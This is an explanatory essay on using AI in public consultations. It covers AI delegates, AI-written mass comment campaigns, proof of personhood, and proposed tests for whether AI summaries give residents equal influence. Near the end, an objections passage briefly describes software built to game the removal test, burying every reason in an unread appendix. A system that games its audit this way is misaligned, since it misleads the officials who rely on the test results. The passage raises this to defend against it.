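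Anthis and colleagues then let 746 Americans try three methods. Participants rated their satisfaction 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it "was steamrolled". Everyone else in these discussions was an AI agent, so the ratings can't show how delegates compare with a real meeting. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison.

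### Delegates for people who stay silent

A town could go further and create delegates for residents who never respond. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Nowé and Lenaerts, 2025) studies series of votes in which some people are absent. It finds that absence makes the results significantly less fair over time, and that delegates trained on the absent voters' preferences reliably reduce this unfairness. That is a good reason to use delegates if the aim is to match decisions to what people want, but it is less clear that delegates make people political equals.

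If political equality means equal opportunity, the argument from apathy implies that residents who could easily have responded, but didn't care to, don't need a delegate because they have no complaint. Other residents work long hours or find official forms difficult. A ten-minute interview that let a delegate respond for them to a year of consultations would give them a better opportunity to take part, as long as the delegate predicted their views about as well as other people's.

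Wodak treats low participation as a problem in itself and wants the decision to depend on each person's own choices. A delegate built from someone's age and address doesn't achieve this, just as an assistant who guessed what an absent coauthor would have written wouldn't make that person an equal coauthor. A delegate built from a person's own answers does give them some influence, because different answers could have led to different votes. Inviting silent residents to an interview would also help the state meet its duty, in Wodak's account, to seek their contributions.

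One objection to delegates is that people who take part in a discussion hear reasons and change their minds, and Low and colleagues point out that a delegate's owner misses this. The evidence so far shows a small difference. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and by 13.9 when an agent joined for them. But those people had just given an interview on the topic, unlike someone whose delegate runs unattended for months. *Generative AI voting* (2024) recommends using delegates for abstaining voters only temporarily, with the aim of bringing those voters back.

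The council should create delegates only for people who ask for one, because not taking part can be a deliberate choice. Residents may boycott a consultation because they think the council has already decided, or stay away from a referendum with a minimum turnout in the hope that it fails. A delegate created without their permission would turn that refusal into a vote, using data they probably gave the council for another purpose. Permission should also be limited to particular subjects, since a person who wants help with parking consultations hasn't agreed to have a delegate represent them on housing.

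### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

Permission is also the main issue when an organisation sends comments in other people's names. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District considered rules that would charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, according to Canary Media. More than 20,000 emails opposed the rules, while insiders said a typical agenda item attracts only a handful of comments. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

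Public records later showed that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy software, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, while three knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to establish how many emails were false, because even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. California Environmental Voters, which had supported the rules, asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate.

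The headline also overstates how certain the effect was. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court, and the consultant behind the campaign said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. CiviClick did not answer questions about its use of AI. Its chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so a 4% response rate would have been enough to produce 20,000 genuine messages.

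A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that an AI software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group, sent at least 85 letters opposing a rule on gas water heaters. The air district's staff noted the apparent local opposition and recommended a one-year delay.

A resident who agrees with a letter and chooses to send it is still one person with one voice, even if AI wrote it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, acknowledges that AI has helped individuals draft comments. But AI can also hide the fact that letters have a common author. CiviClick advertises custom letters in place of identical ones. If the drivers' club had sent the council 300 differently worded versions of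 its letter, software that groups duplicates might have counted them as 300 independent opinions.

Comment counts can be inflated without AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's website for comments on proposed rules, could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people. When Marcum and Haddad tested this, the displayed total for one proposal jumped from 310 to over a million (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000.

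### Checking who is behind a comment

An agency could ask every commenter for proof of identity. This would make it much harder to comment in a stranger's name, but it would also give officials a record of who said what. A tenant might not want to criticise the housing department on record, and someone without identity documents couldn't comment at all. Contacting people afterwards to check that they wrote their comments is less intrusive, but the South Coast agency received too few answers to draw a conclusion.

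Smaller hurdles can also exclude people. In April 2026 Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped accepting appeals by email because of long, error-filled submissions written with AI. Appeals must now be made by web form or post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that staff worried about accessibility and about people who were not "tech savvy". One official doubted that the change would work, since anyone could paste AI text into the form. The office also charges €50 per appeal. If public comments cost that much, 20,000 of them would come to €1 million. An industry might pay that to defeat an expensive rule, but many residents would not comment if they had to pay €50.

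Proof of personhood tries to limit each person to one voice without revealing who they are. A typical scheme works like this:

1. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for instance with a passport or an iris scan, and gives them a digital credential.
2. When the person comments, the credential generates a code for that consultation. It always generates the same code for the same consultation, so the council can reject a second comment.
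3. It generates a different code for every other consultation, so officials can't link the person's comments to one another.

The council learns very little about the commenter, but the issuer may hold sensitive data such as iris scans, which nobody can replace after a leak. People without the right documents or a suitable phone may be unable to enrol. The scheme also can't show that the holder wrote the comment or believes it. A campaign could pay to use people's credentials, or persuade people to lend them. A credential could still enforce a limit of one AI delegate per person, though.

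### Counting arguments instead of comments

An agency could also stop treating the number of comments as evidence of public support. American law already leans this way. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes that the Administrative Procedure Act focuses on the substance of unique arguments and doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Under this approach, 20,000 emails that make the same point about the cost of heaters count as one argument, whoever wrote them.

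This approach intrudes less on privacy than the other remedies, because an argument about cost is equally good if its author is anonymous. Anonymity works less well for testimony. "My mother needs the step-free route to the clinic" is evidence only if it is true, so officials may need to check. The approach also favours people who can think of something new to say, since a resident who agrees with an earlier comment adds nothing. And a language model can produce 200 distinct arguments as easily as 200 versions of one, which would leave officials with less time for each resident's point.

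Counting arguments also discards what Verba called pressure, the information about how many people want something. The town could collect that separately. Anyone could submit an argument anonymously, and the council would publish the arguments without treating their number as a measure of support. It would then mail a single-use code for a short ballot to every adult on its register, without recording who received which code, so nobody could trace a vote to a name. The ballot would still miss people who aren't on the register, and it couldn't stop a resident from giving the code to a campaign.

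## Testing an AI system for equal voice

To test how much each resident's comment contributed to a summary, an evaluator can change the comments, run the software again and compare the outputs, since inspecting the language model won't show this. The evaluator first has to decide exactly what to look for. Grossi points out that developers can't choose the right algorithm for an "inclusive" platform until somebody defines inclusion precisely, and that even a modest aim, such as giving ideas few people have seen a chance to be noticed, has no agreed formal definition.

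### Five tests

| Test | What the evaluator changes | What the evaluator measures | What failure looks like | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap | Which of two people submitted which view | Differences in the output | The output depends on who holds a view | Anonymity is an established condition in voting theory; applying it to AI that reads text is a proposal |
| Removal | Leaves out one person's input | Change in the output, beyond normal variation between runs | Some people's inputs matter much more than others' without good reason | Proposal |
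| Rewording | Puts the same point in plainer language, dialect or another language | Whether the output still reports the point | The point disappears or changes meaning | Proposal |
| Duplication | Adds copies of an input | Reported support for the point, and the space it gets | One person gains weight by sending copies, or several people who send the same letter count as one | Proposal, with evidence from simulations |
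| Group representation | Nothing | The largest like-minded group with nothing on the list | A group large enough to have a claim is left out | Established for lists of statements |

Software that never receives names or other details about the senders automatically passes a simple swap test. In a harder version, each person keeps their own writing style, so the evaluator has to rewrite both comments and ask other people to confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.

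The rewording test needs the same check. The test is useful mainly because it separates how people write from what they think, which is difficult with ordinary consultation data. In the first version of the audit of Canada's AI consultation, Mahajan found that the shortest fifth of submissions scored about 0.04 lower for coverage than comparable longer ones, against an average of just over 0.5. Submissions with assertive language scored about 0.02 higher. Mahajan adjusted for other features of the text, but people who write briefly or forcefully may also hold different opinions. Rewriting the same submission in several styles would show whether style was the cause.

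The right result of a duplication test depends on who sent the copies. If one resident sends a letter ten times, the system's output shouldn't change. If ten residents each send it once, the reported support should rise from one to ten, though the argument doesn't need ten times the space. Software that receives only the text can't tell these cases apart.

### Measuring one person's influence

To run the removal test, the evaluator produces many summaries with a person's comment and many without it. Some differences between them will have nothing to do with the comment, because a language model can write different summaries of the same text. One way to allow for this is to measure person i's influence as

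influence of i = C_i − (N + N_i)/2

C_i is the average difference between a summary generated with i's comment and one generated without it. N is the average difference between two summaries of all the comments, and N_i is the average difference between two summaries generated without i's comment. This formula is a proposal, not an established measure.

Suppose five residents comment on closing the main street. Ana mentions cleaner air, Cleo mentions the step-free route to the clinic, and Eli mentions the traffic that would move to his street. Ben and Dev say shops would lose trade. The evaluator compares two summaries by counting the reasons that appear in only one of them. Summaries of all five comments always include cleaner air and lost trade, but they include Eli's reason 80% of the time and Cleo's 40%. They never include a reason that nobody gave, and removing one reason from the comments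 doesn't affect how often the others appear.

Two summaries of all five comments differ on Cleo's reason (the clinic) 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) and on Eli's reason 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so N is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. Without Cleo's comment, no summary mentions the clinic, so a summary of all five comments and a summary of the other four differ on the clinic 40% of the time. They differ on Eli's reason 32% of the time, so C_i is 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.72. Two summaries of the other four comments differ only on Eli's reason, so N_i is 0.32. Cleo's influence is 0.72 − (0.80 + 0.32)/2 = 0.16.

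| Person removed | C_i | N_i | Influence | Square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Dev | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Eli | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

Without the correction for random variation, Ben would seem to have more influence than Cleo, even though removing his comment changes nothing. In this example, a person's influence is the square of the change their comment makes to the probability that the summary mentions their reason. The square root is easier to interpret because it gives the size of that change. Eli's influence is four times Cleo's because Eli's comment changes the probability by twice as much.

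Ben and Dev score zero because they gave the same reason, so it stays in the summary when either comment is removed. One solution is to compare the numbers in the summaries as well as the reasons. If a summary says that two people worried about the shops, removing Ben should change "two" to "one". Another solution, following the logic of the Penrose-Banzhaf index, is to repeat the test on random selections of the comments, including each comment half the time. Dev's comment would then be absent from half the selections, so Ben's average score would be 0.5.

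Ana would still score 1.0, because nobody else mentioned air. That gap comes from what other people wrote, so it doesn't show that the software treated Ben unfairly. The evaluator should compare people in similar positions, such as Ana and Cleo, who each gave a reason that nobody else gave. The software reports Ana's reason every time but Cleo's only 40% of the time, and that difference needs an explanation.

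In a large consultation, one comment's effect may be too small to detect. Suppose a comment raises the chance that a summary mentions a reason from 40% to 44%. With 20 runs that include the comment and 20 that don't, the estimate of that difference would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Even with 1,200 runs of each, the standard error would be about 2 points. A more practical test is to remove 30 short comments at once, then 30 long ones that make similar points, and compare how the summary changes. This can reveal a bias against people who write briefly, but not how much influence any one of them had.

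The formula also doesn't measure whether a comment moved the output toward or away from what the commenter wanted. Cleo's comment would count as influential even if the software misread it and reported that residents wanted to move the clinic. Counting violations of the participation condition, under which nobody should do worse by speaking up, would catch this. Bachmann and colleagues also propose comparing the actual output with one produced without anyone's views. If most people prefer the output produced without their views, including those views made the result worse. These figures depend heavily on the test cases, so Bachmann and colleagues call for shared benchmarks.

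### Auditing questions for experts

In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) applied the group representation test to real discussions. Participants in Deliberative Polls propose questions for a panel of experts, which has time for only a few. The researchers checked whether the chosen questions met justified representation, the guarantee that a large enough like-minded group isn't left out. They audited 12 sessions from polls on US democratic reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. Participants proposed 48 to 293 questions per session, and the experts answered 7 to 11.

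De and colleagues treated each proposed question as one participant. They looked for the largest group whose members were all closer to one unchosen question than any of them was to any chosen question. They then calculated a score by dividing the group's size by the number of participants needed to claim a place among the chosen questions. A score of 1 or more means the selection violates justified representation, and lower scores are better.

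| How the questions were chosen | Range of scores | Sessions scoring below 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By moderators, at the time | 0.74–2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| At random (average) | 1.08–1.46 | 0 of 12 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average of 100 attempts) | 0.55–1.05 | 9 of 12 |
| Written by GPT-4o (best of 100 attempts) | 0.28–0.58 | 12 of 12 |
| By software that picks the best-scoring set of participants' own questions | 0.24–0.53 | 12 of 12 |

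In the worst session, about 60 of the 293 participants shared a complaint, when 27 would have been enough for a violation. GPT-4o's average score was better than the moderators' in 10 of the 12 sessions. But the last two methods in the table choose whichever questions score best, while the moderators didn't know about the score and may have wanted questions that were clear or useful to everyone.

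The weakest part of the audit is how it estimates what people wanted. De and colleagues assumed that people care about a question to the extent that its text resembles the question they proposed. They checked their software on pairs of questions that people had labelled as having the same or different meanings, but they couldn't ask the participants which questions they cared about. Someone might care a lot about a question they didn't think to propose. So the finding that half the moderators' lists failed doesn't prove that participants felt unrepresented, but it is a good reason to collect their own ratings. Collecting them would be easier because De and colleagues have built the audit into an online platform that organisers have used for hundreds of deliberations.

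### Rules for choosing arguments

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, propose stricter tests for software that chooses which arguments people see before a binding vote. They set out seven criteria:

| Criterion | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Determinism | Two runs on the same data give the same list |
| Evidence locality | Changing an unrelated argument doesn't change an argument's score |
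| Author blindness | Shuffling the authors' identities doesn't change the ranking |
| Semantic abstinence | Replacing every text with a meaningless label doesn't change the list |
| Reproducibility | An auditor can rebuild any past list from the archive |
| Contestability | An auditor can trace each part of a score to public evidence |
| Configurability | People can change the settings for their own list and see the effect |

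Their own rule meets all seven. An argument's score is its own endorsements plus a share of the endorsements of any arguments it supports or rebuts. In an example about extending night buses, one argument is that the city could use its existing buses. This argument has 12 endorsements and rebuts an objection that has 39. If the share is one half, the argument's score is 12 + 19.5 = 31.5.

Semantic abstinence rules out any software that reads arguments when choosing among them, so an AI summary can't satisfy it. Syed and colleagues would let a language model label arguments as people submit them, because those people could see and dispute the labels. Their criteria therefore mostly describe an alternative to AI summaries, although one of them, author blindness, is the same as the simple swap test.

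The rule was tested in about 17,000 runs with simulated voters. In a typical setting, voters saw up to 20 arguments for each side, which covered 80.6% of the reasons anyone had given by the end. A selector that could read labels listing each argument's reasons covered 83.7%. Most of the remaining gap arose because early voters voted before others had written their arguments, which no selection method can fix.

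The simulations also included a version of the duplication test, in which a group making up a quarter of the electorate flooded the system with near-identical arguments. The 20 arguments the rule chose then covered 22% of the reasons if every link between arguments counted fully, and 37% if each link counted in proportion to how many people had asserted it. Choosing 20 at random covered 44%. With proportional counting, though, the rule's top five arguments covered 32% of the reasons, compared with 19% for five chosen at random.

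Real voters may behave differently. Syed and colleagues also didn't examine whether the rule disadvantages minorities, whose arguments tend to collect fewer endorsements. This is a serious gap, because software that always shows the most endorsed arguments may never show a view that 10% of people hold, even if it doesn't take into account who wrote each argument.

### Collective Constitutional AI

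In an early attempt to give the public a say over a language model, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans in 2023 to help write its constitution, a list of principles that developers use to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis. The sample matched US adults by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

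After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers ranked them by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies the approval rates of the opinion clusters, and took the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 distinct ideas. A simple majority wasn't enough for a statement to qualify, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. There were two clusters, and the lowest qualifying score was 0.723. Since neither approval rate can exceed 1, at least 72% of each cluster had to approve a statement, so the smaller cluster could block it.

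The researchers trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. They compared the models' social biases, knowledge, mathematical ability and political opinions, and asked people to rate how helpful and harmless the models were. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability, and did about as well in knowledge and mathematics.

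None of these tests measured how much difference any participant had made. Lower social bias is a result about demographic fairness, and one employee working alone might have achieved it by writing a good list of principles. Huang and colleagues say that every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote, which is a claim about opportunity. They also acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this question remained open.

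An evaluator could still run part of the removal test, because the researchers published the anonymised votes and their code. The evaluator could delete one person's votes, recalculate the scores, and check whether any principle entered or left the list. Retraining the model without each of the 1,002 participants in turn would take far more computation.

### Equality as a constraint

Once evaluators can measure unequal influence, a council has to decide how to use the measurement. Let Q be a system's quality and G the largest gap in influence between people in similar positions. If the council treats equality as a constraint, it picks the system with the highest Q among those where G is below a fixed limit. A council that treats equality as one goal among several picks the system with the highest Q − λG, where λ is the amount of quality it would give up to reduce the gap by 1.

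| System | Quality (Q) | Influence gap (G) | Q − 20G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 0.6 | 78 |
| B | 86 | 0.2 | 82 |
| C | 80 | 0.1 | 78 |

With a limit of 0.25, the constraint selects system B, and so does the trade-off if λ is 20. If an upgrade then raises A's quality to 95, A's combined score rises to 83 and the trade-off selects A, although A's influence gap hasn't changed. The constraint still selects B, whose quality is now nine points lower than A's instead of four.

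Syed and colleagues defend this approach by comparing their criteria to the secret ballot. People defend ballot secrecy as a condition that any voting method must meet before methods are compared in other ways, not as a way to measure preferences more accurately. In their simulations, not reading the arguments reduced coverage by about three percentage points. The loss from the constraint in Revel and colleagues' ranking experiment was also small. The loss from equalising influence over an AI summary could be much larger, and neither result measures it.

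The council needs a minimum as well as a limit on the gap, because a system that ignores everyone has no gap. It could require, for example, that every distinct reason appear in at least 95% of runs. If no system meets both conditions, the council has to do without one, for instance by having staff read the comments, whereas with a trade-off it would always end up choosing some system, however unequal.

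No cut-off for exclusion is obviously correct. Mahajan classed people as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average, which excluded 16.9% of people on the education questions. A cut-off of half a standard deviation would have excluded 31.8%, and one of two standard deviations 1.6%. Unlike a fixed standard, these cut-offs also move with the average, so a summary that covered everyone better could still "exclude" as many people.

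The council could also have several officials summarise the same comments and run the tests on their summaries. This would show whether the software represents the comments less equally than the officials it replaces, but the officials' summaries may themselves be too unequal to serve as the standard. The rule in *Reynolds v. Sims*, that districts have equal populations as nearly as practicable, suggests a stricter approach, in which the council would aim for no gap and have to justify any that remained.

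Bachmann and colleagues want the people affected to agree on measures and thresholds before development starts. Otherwise, a developer could choose a limit that its system already meets. They suggest setting numerical thresholds by a method based on the median, which makes exaggeration less useful. If five residents propose limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the median is 0.2 and the average is 0.36. If the resident who proposed 1.0 had proposed 0.3 instead, the average would drop to 0.22 but the median would still be 0.2.

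### Objections to the tests

How much a comment changes a summary is a poor measure of its effect on the decision. Six words from one comment might persuade councillors to keep the route to the clinic, even if another comment adds three sentences that none of them care about. An evaluator could measure the effect on decisions more directly by giving different groups of officials summaries with and without a reason and comparing what they decide, but few councils have enough officials for a reliable experiment. A more practical option is to have residents and officials mark in advance which reasons could change the plan, and give those more weight when comparing summaries.

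Developers can also design a system just to pass the test. If the removal test counts reasons, software could mention every reason in a long appendix that nobody reads. De and colleagues' audit carries a similar risk, because the best-scoring methods choose and grade questions by the same kind of text similarity. The question sets their software chose still scored well when other language software graded them, but asking participants would be a stronger check. Evaluators can make gaming harder by keeping the test comments secret and testing the full process, including what officials read.

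Whoever sets the question and writes the prompt has more influence than any participant. For example, "How should we close the main street?" leaves no natural place for people who want to keep it open. The tests can't detect this influence because every run uses the same question. Similarly, Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of their list of stakeholders because the developer decides how the system responds to everyone else.

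Making the public constitution involved many such choices. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. They removed proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They also took the limit of 95 ideas from Anthropic's own constitution. The starting statements were necessary because participants in trials without them were often confused. The researchers think these statements probably made little difference, since participants voted on so many others.

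An evaluator can measure the operator's influence by changing the prompt instead of a comment. If replacing "summarise the main themes" with "list every distinct reason" adds 12 reasons, and no resident's comment adds more than one, the prompt affects the output far more than any single comment does. Someone has to write the prompt, so the remedy is to publish it and let residents object before the consultation opens. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* include a questionnaire in which organisers report what mandate they gave the members and how well the members understood the question. Organisers are badly placed to judge their own framing, so participants should answer such questions too.

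Finally, officials may ignore the result, and asking residents whether they felt heard won't reveal that they did. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 Americans to vote on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. Some first spoke with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes. Some saw other participants' predicted positions and could listen to their experiences. The researchers had arranged for every decision to go against the participant.

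People who saw the display trusted the outcome 0.71 standard deviations more, and those who gave an interview felt 0.51 standard deviations more heard. Yet nobody's vote or interview could have changed the result. Helping people understand why others disagree is valuable, and it may help the losing side accept a fair decision. But an official could use the same tools to make people content with a consultation that had no effect. A better check would be to have officials record their preferred decision before and after reading the summary. If they never changed their minds over dozens of consultations, even summaries that passed all five tests probably gave residents no influence.
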